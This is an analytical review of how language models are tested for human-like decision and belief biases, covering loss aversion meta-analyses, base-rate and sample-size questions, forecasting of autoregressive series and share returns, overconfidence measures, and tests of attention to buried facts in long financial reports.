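| Gamble | Certain | Risk-neutral | Other |

Bini and colleagues call the human pattern a clear violation of expected utility, but it is one only if the person strictly prefers each option they chose. That is a fair assumption about most people, but a risk-neutral program that breaks ties based on some quirk of the wording could give the same answers every time.

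Changing both the certain gain in Problem 11 and the certain loss in Problem 12 to 490 would remove the doubt. The certain options would then lead to 1,490 and 1,510, while the gambles would stay the same. Anyone who prefers 1,490 to the gamble must also prefer 1,510 to it, so taking the certain gain and then gambling on the loss would clearly violate the theory. A risk-neutral respondent would do the reverse, gambling in Problem 11 and taking the certain loss in Problem 12, which the present scoring counts as "other".

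Bini and colleagues write that the same participants answered both problems, but Kahneman and Tversky gave them to two different groups, so nobody in the experiment answered both. Of the 70 people who saw Problem 11, 84% took the certain gain, and of the 68 who saw Problem 12, 69% gambled. If the groups were alike, between 53% and 69% of people would have shown the human-like pattern of doing both, so it was probably the most common pattern, though perhaps only just a majority. The models see both problems in one prompt, so they can also notice more easily that the totals match.

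### Unknown probabilities

When a question gives no probabilities, the usual benchmark is subjective expected utility, which requires respondents to form their own probabilities and then choose as if these were known. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, respondents break this rule if they strictly prefer to bet on the urn known to be half red and half black, whichever colour wins. That preference implies that red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two must sum to one.

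Indifference is a problem here too, because a person who gives each colour a chance of exactly one half may pick the known urn both times. A better test pays 105 dollars for a win from the unknown urn and 100 for a win from the known one. At least one colour must have an even chance or better in the unknown urn, and a win there now pays more, so choosing the known urn for both colours is a violation. A test that covers only one colour can't show a violation, since the respondent may believe that the unknown urn contains more of the other.

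Ellsberg thought the choices could be reasonable, and some people who understood the rule they were breaking stood by their choices. A person who has seen 50 red balls go into an urn has much better grounds for saying "one half" than someone who knows nothing, but a single probability doesn't show the difference. Outside the laboratory, unknown odds often mean that someone else knows more, as when a stranger offers to sell a car cheaply, and worst-case reasoning is a sensible defence against them.

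The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a bettor who tosses a coin to choose a colour has exactly a one-half chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever its contents. But this works only for someone who can take either side of the bet. Many investors can buy a share but can't easily bet against it, so they still face unknown odds. Testers can fairly report that a model's choices violate subjective expected utility, but this is weaker evidence of a mistake than a wrong answer about a fair coin.

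### How loss averse people are

If the purpose is to imitate people, the benchmark is what people do. For loss aversion, researchers disagree about what that is. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown's data in 2025 and, according to Yechiam and Tarabeih, found only 1.07 for bets with equal gains and losses in no particular order, which was not significantly different from 1. (Yechiam has argued for years that people are not generally loss averse.)

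| Analysis | Evidence | Mean λ | A model with λ = 1.1 would seem | A model with λ = 2 would seem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 607 published and unpublished estimates | 1.96 | Much less loss averse than people | Typical |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | Raw data behind 19 estimates | 1.31 | Slightly less loss averse | Much more loss averse |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Equal, unordered bets in Brown's data | 1.07 | Typical | Much more loss averse |

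Part of the gap comes from which studies each team included and how it obtained its estimates. Brown's team accepted almost any study that estimated λ, including studies of share prices and television game shows, and used their reported estimates. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used only published experiments on bets that mixed gains and losses, and only those with available raw data. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to all of them.

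Using one version matters because λ has several definitions. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, λ depends on the unit of currency if the exponents for gains and losses, α and β, differ:

$$\lambda_{\text{cents}}=\lambda_{\text{dollars}}\times 100^{\,\alpha-\beta}$$

If α is 0.8 and β is 0.9, a person whose λ is 2 when amounts are measured in dollars has a λ of 1.26 when they are measured in cents, even though their behaviour is the same. Giving both exponents the same value, as Walasek's team did, avoids this problem.

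The type of average also matters. A person with a λ of 2 weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, and a person with a λ of 0.5 does the reverse, yet their mean is 1.25. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), a working paper by Brown's team, found 85 cases with both a mean and a median across individuals. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Results also vary widely between studies. Under the team's preferred model, the true value in a new study could lie anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.8, and the design features they recorded explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Unpublished papers gave values about 0.27 lower than published ones. That difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, λ would still be near 1.7.

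Critics blame much of the remaining loss aversion on how experimenters ask the question. In a common method, participants see a fixed gain of $100 paired with possible losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100, and say which bets they would accept. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) points out that answering this list at random gives an average λ of about 3.5, because the list allows very high values but hardly any below 1. Listing losses from smallest to largest may also encourage people to accept only the bet with the smallest loss.

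In tests of these ideas, online participants decided whether to accept hypothetical bets. When the bets offered a gain of 6 dollars against mostly smaller losses, only 23% accepted an even chance of winning or losing 6 dollars. Putting the bets in random order lowered the average λ, the measure of loss aversion, from 1.59 to 1.32. When the losses were also spaced evenly around 6 dollars, 51% accepted the same bet and the average λ was 0.92. Loss aversion returned at higher stakes, with a λ of 1.54 for amounts around 100 dollars.

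The evenly spaced list is also biased, since someone who just accepts the better half of the bets will get a λ near 1. But participants responded strongly to the size of the loss, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole result.

Wording also affects people's choices. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) reports how people responded to an even chance of winning 2,000 dollars or losing 500. When asked whether they would play the gamble, 45% said yes, but 78% chose it when asked to pick between the gamble and zero dollars for certain.

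Calling a model's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, "human-like" is unreliable unless people have answered the same questions. Bini and colleagues count refusing to risk 100 dollars to win 110 as human-like. If utility is otherwise linear, that refusal requires a λ above 1.1, and Zeif and Yechiam's figure of 1.54 for similar amounts supports the label. At stakes of 10 or 11 dollars, the typical person might well accept the bet, and the human-like answer would then also be the rational one.

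### Biases as sensible responses to limits

Other critics accept that people break the textbook rules but deny that they are wrong to do so. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a rule of thumb is rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, a view known as ecological rationality. For example, investors who simply split their money equally among the available funds often do about as well as those who calculate a textbook-optimal portfolio, because estimates of future returns are so unreliable. Loss aversion may be similarly justified for people close to poverty, because a bad loss would leave them hungry, while an equal gain would make them only a little more comfortable.

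Resource rationality, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, starts from limits inside the head. The rational response is the one that makes the best use of limited time and mental effort. The urn problem shows how this can turn an apparent error into good sense. Suppose that correct answers vary around a default with variance τ², and that a person's mental arithmetic adds random error with variance σ². The guess with the smallest average squared error gives the arithmetic a weight of

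$$k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

and gives the rest of the weight to the default. If the arithmetic is as noisy as the answers are varied, k is one half, which is close to the value that people's typical answers imply.

These arguments have limits. Equal splitting depends on which funds are offered, so in a pension plan with four share funds and one bond fund, everyone who split equally would put 80% of their savings into shares. Mental limits can explain any error if the researcher chooses the limits afterwards, so the explanation needs independent evidence, such as answers that improve as people get more time or report less doubt. Barberis's example of costly managed funds is also hard to explain this way, since choosing an index fund would take less thought.

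A good explanation of an error doesn't make the answer correct. A customer who pays too much for a share because an adviser's arithmetic was noisy has still lost money. For screening, therefore, the right answer to the urn problem remains 0.97. An error is also much harder to excuse in a model that can write out the calculation than in a person guessing in a laboratory. The limits matter more in simulation, where the aim is to reproduce the conditions under which people go wrong.

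### Choosing for someone else

A system that invests for a client is also harder to judge against a fixed benchmark. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one. Each can choose either an even chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant or a guaranteed table at the dull one. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't. If these values are utilities, Nate's choice has the higher expected utility, though arguably Kate's dislike of uncertainty belongs in her utilities. Either way, an assistant given only their tastes and the odds would not have enough information to choose a restaurant for either of them.

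If the system's job is to choose as the client would, the correct λ also depends on the client. The system should accept the bet of 110 dollars against 100 for a client who weighs gains and losses equally, and reject it for a client with a λ of 2.

Clatterbuck and colleagues call a system of this kind a proxy agent and contrast it with an off-the-shelf tool, whose developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk. Human agents follow both patterns. A personal assistant works on terms agreed with the client, while lawyers must also follow their profession's standards. Some limits on a proxy are justified, because one that copies a reckless client can harm other people and leave nobody clearly responsible.

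The client's stated preference may also be a mistake. Someone may refuse the bet to win 110 or lose 100 only because of narrow framing, and a good adviser would show them the combined risk before deciding which preference to follow. Preferences are also difficult to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones and that different methods give inconsistent results. Zeif and Yechiam's participants looked loss averse or neutral depending on the list of bets.

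A client also cannot give instructions for every decision in advance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* stresses that the model's own attitude to risk then guides its choices, and that this can affect how a whole market allocates resources if many clients delegate to models. Measuring a model's λ without instructions is therefore a useful way to describe its default. To judge how well the model acts for a client, a tester would have to describe clients with different attitudes to risk and check whether its choices follow them. Its probability estimates should stay the same for every client. A bold client and a cautious one may want to invest different amounts with the star fund manager, but both need to know that the chance of real skill is 23%.

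## Testing beliefs: representativeness, extrapolation and overconfidence

An investor judging a fund manager by three good years has to weigh a striking record against the share of managers who are skilled, which is the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 question about whether Jack is an engineer or a lawyer poses the same problem outside finance, and testers now use it to see whether a model takes base rates into account at all.

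### Engineers and lawyers

Respondents read that Jack is 45, married with four children, conservative, careful and ambitious. He has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They are told that his description comes from a set of 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers, and are asked how likely he is to be an engineer. People tend to give much the same answer whether the set includes 70 engineers or 30, because Jack sounds like an engineer.

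Suppose that the description is four times likelier for an engineer than for a lawyer. With 30 engineers in the set, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{30}{70}\times 4=\frac{12}{7},\qquad P(\text{engineer})=\frac{12}{19}\approx 63\%$$

and with 70 engineers it gives

$$\frac{70}{30}\times 4=\frac{28}{3},\qquad P(\text{engineer})=\frac{28}{31}\approx 90\%$$

Someone who ignored the base rate would treat the two professions as equally common and answer 80% both times, which is too high in one version and too low in the other.

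Bini and colleagues put both versions of the problem in one prompt. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational answers in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus never did, but only 10 of its 100 replies were human-like. The other 90 fell into the "other" group, which could include estimates that moved too little with the base rate as well as estimates that moved the wrong way.

*CogBias* lists base rate neglect in its judgement family, but its scores for that family don't cover it. The questions come from the battery by Malberg and colleagues, which has no heading for base rate neglect. The scores, which are average shifts of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points in three older models, are better read as evidence about other errors, such as anchoring.

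### Sample sizes, conjunctions and coins

In the hospital question, a town's larger hospital has about 45 births a day and its smaller one about 15. The respondent has to say which records more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The share of boys varies more in small samples, so the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25. People usually answer that the numbers will be about the same.

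The post office question applies the same principle to height, but less successfully. Each day 25 men register at one office and 100 at another, and the national average height for men is 5 feet 9 inches. The intended answer is that the office with 25 men has more days on which the average is six feet or more. But men's heights have a standard deviation of about three inches, so the average of 25 men has a standard error of 0.6 inches, and six feet is five standard errors above the mean. Even at the smaller office, such a day would occur only about once in 10,000 years. A respondent who worked this out could defend answering that there is no reason to expect a difference over one year, but the scoring counts that answer as a mistake.

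The third sample size question involves two urns with the same mix of red and green beads. A respondent can draw 9 times from an urn of 10 beads or 15 times from an urn of 100, putting each bead back before the next draw. Because of the replacement, the size of the urn is irrelevant and 15 draws are better than 9. If 60% of the beads are red, the majority colour in the sample matches the urn's 79% of the time with 15 draws and 73% with 9. The tempting mistake is to think that 9 draws from the urn of 10 show nearly all of its beads. GPT-4 made this mistake in all 100 runs, although it answered the other two sample size questions correctly every time.

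In the conjunction question, Linda is a former student activist, which tempts people to rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". The gambler's fallacy question is even easier because it states that the coin is unbiased and mentions only one head, whereas people feel that tails is due mainly when there has been a run of heads. All four large models answered both questions correctly in every run.

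The table shows the percentage of rational replies in 100 runs, with the percentage of human-like replies in brackets where it is above zero.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size: hospitals | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Sample size: post offices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 (100) |
| Sample size: urns | 0 (100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Base rates | 100 | 0 (10) | 100 | 100 |
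| Conjunction fallacy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Confirmation bias | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 (76) |
| Anchoring | 100 | 43 (57) | 100 | 0 (100) |
| Overprecision | 51 (49) | 99 | 100 | 0 (100) |
| Overestimation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 (100) |

Llama 3 70B gave most of the human-like answers. It was mostly rational on five questions and mostly human-like on the other five, including the four-card test of confirmation bias. That test shows cards marked E, K, 4 and 7 and asks which ones to turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Only E and 7 could break the rule, but people tend to turn over the 4, which fits the rule whatever is on its other side.

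A model can also appear rational because it has memorised the relevant facts. In the anchoring question, people estimate what percentage of the UN's members are African countries after a wheel of fortune has stopped at 10 or 65. A model that has memorised that the answer is 54 of 193 can calculate 28% without a starting point. A better test of anchoring would use a figure that the model hasn't memorised.

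The twelve models differed widely by generation and size. On the belief questions, the large newer models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than the older models, and about 24 points more likely than the small newer ones. In the Gemini family, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, so by then the battery could no longer measure further improvement.

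### Forecasting a random series

The forecasting task that Bini and colleagues added to their questions comes from an experiment by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*. The series that respondents forecast follows the rule

$$x_t=\mu+\rho\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where ε is random noise and ρ is the persistence, the share of each value that carries over into the next. This is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). If ρ is 0, every value is a fresh draw and the past is no help. If ρ is 1 and μ is 0, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is simply the latest value.

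In the main human experiment, 207 online participants each saw a graph of 40 past values and then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, earning more for accurate forecasts. Their series had a μ of 0, noise with a standard deviation of 20, and one of six levels of persistence. The researchers never asked anyone to estimate ρ. They recovered it by regressing the forecasts on the latest value:

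$$F_t x_{t+1}=c+\hat\rho\,x_t+u_t$$

where F is the forecast and the slope is the perceived persistence, the ρ that the forecasts imply.

When ρ is 0.2, the best forecast is 10 after a value of 50 and −4 after a value of −20. Someone who instead forecasts 31 and −12.4 has a slope of 0.62, because their forecasts differ by 43.4 when the values differ by 70. The average slope among participants who saw this kind of series was 0.62, so on average they reacted to the latest value about three times as strongly as they should have.

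| True ρ | Perceived ρ, human participants | Best forecast after a value of 50 | Forecast implied by perceived ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 10 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 20 | 38.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 40 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50 | 49.5 |

People overreact most when the latest value is least useful for predicting later ones. Comparing participants with a forecaster who knows the true ρ could be too strict, so Afrouzi and colleagues also compared them with a statistical program that estimated the pattern from the same past values. The program's forecasts were close to those of someone who knew ρ, so lack of data explains little of the human error.

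To run the experiment on AI models, Bini and colleagues generated 100 series at each level of persistence and sent graphs of them to the six models that accept images. Each model made five rounds of forecasts per series, with the whole conversation so far in its prompt. In the one-step-ahead forecasts, the perceived persistence of the three large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) was close to the true value. The three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated persistence, especially when the true value was low, as people do.

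The large models lost this advantage when they had to forecast five steps ahead. Their perceived persistence was then too high, again most of all for series with little persistence. People also do worse at longer horizons. But the size of the models' error is hard to judge from this measure, because the effect of today's value shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step. The regression for a forecast s steps ahead is

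$$F_t x_{t+s}=c+\hat\rho^{\,s}x_t+u_t$$

so a five-step forecast reveals perceived persistence only through a fifth root. With a true ρ of 0.2 and a latest value of 50, the best five-step forecast is 0.016. A model that forecast 0.5 instead would have a slope of 0.01 and a perceived persistence of 0.40, double the true value, even though its forecast was off by only half a unit in a series with noise of 20. At a true ρ of 0.8 the problem mostly disappears: raising perceived persistence to 0.9 means forecasting 29.5 instead of 16.4. The overestimates at high persistence are therefore the ones to worry about.

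The large models' one-step forecasts became worse, and more like those of people, when Bini and colleagues told them that the series was a stationary AR(1) process and gave the formula without the values of μ and ρ. Afrouzi and colleagues had given the same description to some of a group of 204 MIT students, and it made no visible difference to their forecasts. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloads the models. Another possibility is that the models associate the term "AR(1)" with textbook examples, which often have high persistence.

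### A second measure, and why to distrust it

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave a similar task to Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025 that anyone can download. The model read the 40 values as numbers and predicted changes from the latest value rather than the future values themselves. Gao and colleagues asked for changes because people looking at a graph seem to start from the last point and judge how far the line will move. This may also make the task harder. If ρ is 0 and the latest value is 50, the right answer is a fall of 50, so a model that tends to predict small changes will look as if it is extrapolating.

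They measured overreaction by comparing two forecasts of the same value, one made two steps ahead and one made a step later:

$$x_{t+1}-F_t x_{t+1}=a+b\,(F_t x_{t+1}-F_{t-1}x_{t+1})+v_t$$

The left side is the forecast error and the bracket on the right is the revision. A negative b means upward revisions tend to go too far. For Qwen3-32B, b was −0.46 when ρ was 0 and rose steadily to −0.26 when ρ was 1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts as people do and most strongly when persistence is low.

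Afrouzi and colleagues had warned that noise in the forecasts can make b negative without any overreaction. A forecast that happens to be too high raises the revision and lowers the error at the same time. Suppose that a forecaster knows ρ exactly but adds an independent random mistake with variance s² to every forecast. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the series, then

$$b=-\frac{s^2}{\rho^2\sigma^2+2s^2}$$

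When ρ is 0, b equals −0.5, however small the mistakes are. If the mistakes have a standard deviation of 15, b rises to −0.26 when ρ is 1. A merely erratic forecaster would produce almost the same pattern as Qwen3-32B. This doesn't show that the model was only erratic. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, though the model may still respond unevenly to different strings of numbers. Separating the two explanations requires perceived persistence as well as b, because independent mistakes in the forecasts leave the average slope of perceived persistence unchanged.

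### Forecasting share returns

Gao and colleagues' test on real shares avoids this weakness by relating forecasts directly to past returns. They gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Between 2016 and 2024, a share that had returned ten percentage points more in the latest month received a forecast about 3.9 points higher, other things being equal. The same difference a month earlier added 1.1 points, and in older months it added less.

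*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4o with people doing the same task. It uses 1,283 contests on Forcerank, a website where participants ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same shares after receiving twelve weeks of their returns. Both the people and the model favoured recent winners, which was a mistake because returns tended to reverse.

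The most recent week's return had over ten times as much influence on the model's ranking as the return from the week before, compared with about three times for people. A combined measure of extrapolation came to 38 for the model and 12 for people. However, the human participants could also read the news, look up the companies or follow a hunch, while the model was given only a grid of returns. A ranking based on returns alone will follow returns more closely, so the direction of the model's mistake is more informative than the gap between 38 and 12.

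The pattern held under several changes to the test. GPT-4o still favoured recent winners when it saw price charts instead of numbers, though less strongly. When Chen and colleagues asked about the direction of the whole market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers had a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o's. Unlike people, who gave more weight to losses than to gains, GPT-4o gave more weight to gains in the latest two weeks.

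Share returns typically reverse over a week or a month. But winners tend to keep winning over six months to a year, so extrapolating from past returns could look like good judgement over that period. Someone testing an adviser that recommends shares to hold for a year would need to run the test over a year.

### Overconfidence

The test of overprecision asks for ranges and counts how many contain the true value:

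$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,l_i\le x_i\le u_i\,]$$

Here l and u are the ends of each range, x is the true value, and the bracket equals 1 if the range contains x and 0 if not. Bini and colleagues asked for 90% ranges on 20 facts, such as the height of Mount Everest and the year Mozart wrote his first symphony. A well-calibrated respondent should capture the true value in about 18 of them. With so few questions, though, even a perfectly calibrated respondent would by chance capture fewer than 18 about a third of the time, and fewer than 16 about 4% of the time, if the questions were independent. The cut-off for calling someone overconfident therefore matters a good deal, and GPT-4's 51 to 49 split between rational and human-like may simply mean that it was close to the cut-off.

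Very wide ranges also make high coverage easy to achieve. One remedy is the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range. Respondents can improve their scores only by giving ranges as narrow as their knowledge justifies.

General knowledge is an awkward subject for this test, because a very narrow range is justified when a model has learned the exact answer, such as the height of Everest. Some answers also change. NATO had 30 members in 2022 and 32 by 2024, so a model trained on older text could confidently give a number that is out of date.

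Future share returns avoid both problems. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each of about 10,000 randomly chosen cases and asked for an 80% range for the following month. The ranges contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow. Ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns contained it 79.0% of the time. In a well-known survey, company executives gave 80% ranges for the stock market's return that contained the result only 36% of the time.

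The comparison with the executives is too favourable to the model, because the model was given the past returns and could get a sensible range almost directly from them. The executives were also forecasting a different quantity, the return on the whole market. The simple rule is a fairer benchmark, and the model did worse than it.

GPT-4o's central forecasts were less well calibrated than its ranges. The forecasts averaged 2.2% a month, compared with 1.4% for the past returns it had seen and about 1.1% for the following month's returns. Fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative. This is optimism rather than overprecision, and checking only how often returns fell within the ranges would not have revealed it.

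Overestimation means thinking that one's performance is better than it is. Bini and colleagues gave each model ten multiple-choice questions about investing, such as what selling short means, and asked how many it had got right. The error is the guess minus the score. Llama 3 70B overestimated itself every time, and the other three large models never did. But a model with ten correct answers can't overestimate itself, since the highest possible guess is also ten. A quiz can only test strong models for overestimation if it is hard enough that they make mistakes.

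### Whether textbook questions still separate models

The original questions now barely distinguish between the strongest models. Gemini 1.5 Pro got full marks in 2024, and the conjunction and coin questions did not distinguish between the four large models of that generation. A failure on one of them would still be informative, but a pass is weak evidence, as a decision model released in 2026 shows.

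Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, which returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. It answered the original conjunction question correctly 500 times out of 500. They then wrote a version about a different person, with a different occupation and activist group, and it was wrong 500 times out of 500, with an average reported confidence of about 95%. (Whether a model has memorised the famous version is a separate question, to which a later section returns.)

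To see how general the failure was, they wrote 30 more conjunction problems. Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses overall, but it was always right on eleven problems and always wrong on nine. On two others, reversing the order of the options moved its accuracy from 0% to 100%. A battery with a single conjunction question could therefore have given Jev any score from 0% to 100%, depending on the question and the order of its options.

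Jev sometimes succeeded with new wording too, solving three adapted versions of well-known trick puzzles every time. In a new anchoring test, Jev read the sum of two dice and then recommended a prison sentence for shoplifting. Its recommendation averaged 6.25 months after a sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a sum of 9. The test was inspired by an experiment with legal professionals, whose averages were 5.28 and 7.81 months, so Jev did show anchoring, but the effect was about an eighth as large.

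Jev is built for quick decisions, so its failures needn't carry over to chat models that can reason at length, but tests of belief revision have exposed errors in those models too. *DERELAB* (2026) uses problems in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Some involve default reasoning, which relies on rules that usually hold but have exceptions, such as the rule that birds fly. On these, GPT-5.1 updated correctly 97% of the time when the new information agreed with its existing belief and 3.5% when it did not. On problems about what members of a category inherit from it, the figures were 96% and 71%. GPT-5-mini showed a smaller gap on the default problems and almost none on the inheritance problems.

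*DERELAB* calls this confirmation bias, the same term Bini and colleagues use for what their card question tests. GPT-4 answered that question correctly in every run, but it requires only one piece of logic, while *DERELAB* tests whether a model will give up a conclusion it has already reached. This is closer to belief perseverance and conservatism, which the sixteen questions leave out. GPT-5.1's results also differ so much between problem types that it is risky to describe the model as stubborn in general.

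AI models look much better at forecasting real events. On questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson (2026) counts this as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Accuracy on news events depends heavily on finding and weighing information, so a bot can match professionals there and still expect last week's winners to keep winning when given only a column of returns.

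## Testing attention: information that is overlooked or overweighted

Bini and colleagues' sixteen questions do not test for limited attention, but other researchers have begun to test models for it, mostly with long documents. Some of the evidence in humans comes from how share prices react to news that arrives when investors are distracted.

### Distracted investors

*Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) compared 8,166 earnings announcements that American companies made on Fridays, when the weekend may distract investors, with 135,417 made on other weekdays. When earnings differed sharply from analysts' forecasts, share prices reacted 15% less at first to Friday announcements than to others, and 70% more over the following weeks. This delayed reaction made up about 60% of the total reaction to Friday announcements, compared with 40% for other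 days.

However, companies that announce on Fridays are about 10% smaller than the others, and their earnings are more often disappointing. DellaVigna and Pollet still found the effect after allowing for company size, but later researchers found that companies that have announced on a Friday evening also get a muted reaction on other weekdays. This suggests that the effect comes from differences between the companies rather than from the weekend.

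Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2007), in *Driven to Distraction*, measured distraction by the number of other companies reporting earnings on the same day. On the quietest days, shares with the best earnings surprises beat those with the worst by 7.07 percentage points around the announcement and by another 2.81 points over the next 60 days. On the busiest days, the figures were 5.67 and 7.41. If distraction only delayed investors' reaction, the totals for quiet and busy days would be about equal. They are 9.9 and 13.1 points, so distraction may not be the whole explanation, though the 2.81 estimate is imprecise.

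The other half of the category is overreaction to information that stands out, as when EntreMed's shares jumped on old news. Hirshleifer's survey gives another example in funds that hold shares from a single foreign country. Anyone can look up what the holdings are worth, yet the fund's price is slow to follow changes in their value unless the country makes the front page of *The New York Times*.

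### What changes when the reader is a model

People miss things because their time and mental capacity are limited. In a famous experiment, many people who were busy with a task while watching a video failed to notice a woman in a gorilla suit beating her chest. A language model doesn't tire or take time off, and its network processes every token of the prompt, but its answer can still fail to reflect a decisive sentence in that prompt.

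The market evidence also relies on investors reacting later to news they first missed. A model usually answers once, so there is no delayed reaction to measure. The nearest substitute is to ask about the overlooked fact in a separate call, which shows whether the model could have used it.

Confusingly, "attention" is also the name of a component inside the network. When the network processes token i, it gives a weight to that token and each earlier one, and combines information from them:

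$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}=1$$

Here v is the information available from token j and a is its weight. The network does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The weights add up to one, so a longer prompt spreads them over more tokens.

A large attention weight doesn't mean that a token affects the decision, so a test of limited attention in the economic sense has to change a fact and see whether the decision changes. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes "attention sinks", the first few tokens of a prompt, which receive a lot of weight even when they mean little. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists favoured candidates near the top, although the pattern of weights varied a great deal. Attention weights are sometimes related to a model's answers, though. *The Intrusion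 Pathway* (2026) identified heads whose attention to irrelevant text coincides with weaker support for the right answer.

### A test item: the warehouse sale

Suppose an invented company with 100 million shares reports quarterly earnings of $1.10 a share, when analysts expected $1.00. In a note deep in the report, the company discloses that $0.25 of this came from selling a warehouse. Without the sale, it would have earned $0.85 and missed the analysts' forecast. The model is asked to forecast next quarter's earnings per share.

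The scoring rule adapts one from Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*. The tester also prepares five control versions, each with a different neutral sentence in place of the one about the warehouse, so that the whole $1.10 looks like ordinary earnings. Averaging over five matters because inserting any sentence at all can shift a model's answer slightly. The influence of the note under condition c is

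$$I(c)=\frac15\sum_{m=1}^{5}F(N_m,c)-F(T,c)$$

where F is the forecast, T the version with the note and N a control version. If the company's ordinary earnings are steady, the influence should be close to $0.25.

For example, if forecasts from a one-page report average $1.08 without the note and $0.86 with it, the note's influence is $0.22. If forecasts from a 100-page report average $1.07 and $1.02, its influence is $0.05, or 23% of its influence in the short report. A figure above 100% would mean that the model gave the note more weight in the long report than in the short one. In a separate call, the tester asks how much of the earnings came from one-off gains. If the model answers correctly, it could find the fact but failed to use it in the forecast. If the influence is near zero even in the one-page report, the model probably understands accounts poorly, and the item does not measure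 attention.

The same item allows four tests:

| Test | What the tester changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The note comes at the start, middle or end | Wording and total length |
| Distraction | Unrelated text surrounds the report | Everything about the company |
| Prominence | The gain appears in the headline or only in the note | The facts |
| Inference | The note states the gain, or gives only a sale price of $60 million and a book value of $35 million | The gain, $0.25 a share before tax |

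A model may fail the inference test because it got the subtraction wrong, so the tester should also ask it for the gain directly. In the prominence test, a model could have a good reason to treat a buried fact as worse news than a prominent one. In DellaVigna and Pollet's theoretical model, managers who care about the short-term share price release bad news when investors are distracted. The prompt should therefore explain that the company didn't choose the layout.

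### Facts that a model finds but doesn't use

Liu and Liu ran the distraction test on shortened annual reports of twelve American companies. They wrote a risk disclosure for each, such as a loan condition the company was close to breaching, and then added unrelated accounting and legal prose. Their main model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and they measured how much the disclosure raised its probability of recommending a sale. For qwen3.8-max, a larger commercial model, they measured the rise in its stated probability that the company would default within a year.

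| Prompt length in tokens | Qwen3.5 9B: rise in sell probability (points) | qwen3.8-max: rise in default probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

When Liu and Liu asked the smaller model directly about the risk described in the report, it answered correctly for all twelve companies at every prompt length. It also ranked pairs of disclosures by severity correctly 93% of the time in the short prompt and 79% in the longest. But the difference in sell probability between the mildest and the most severe disclosure shrank from 23 points to 4.

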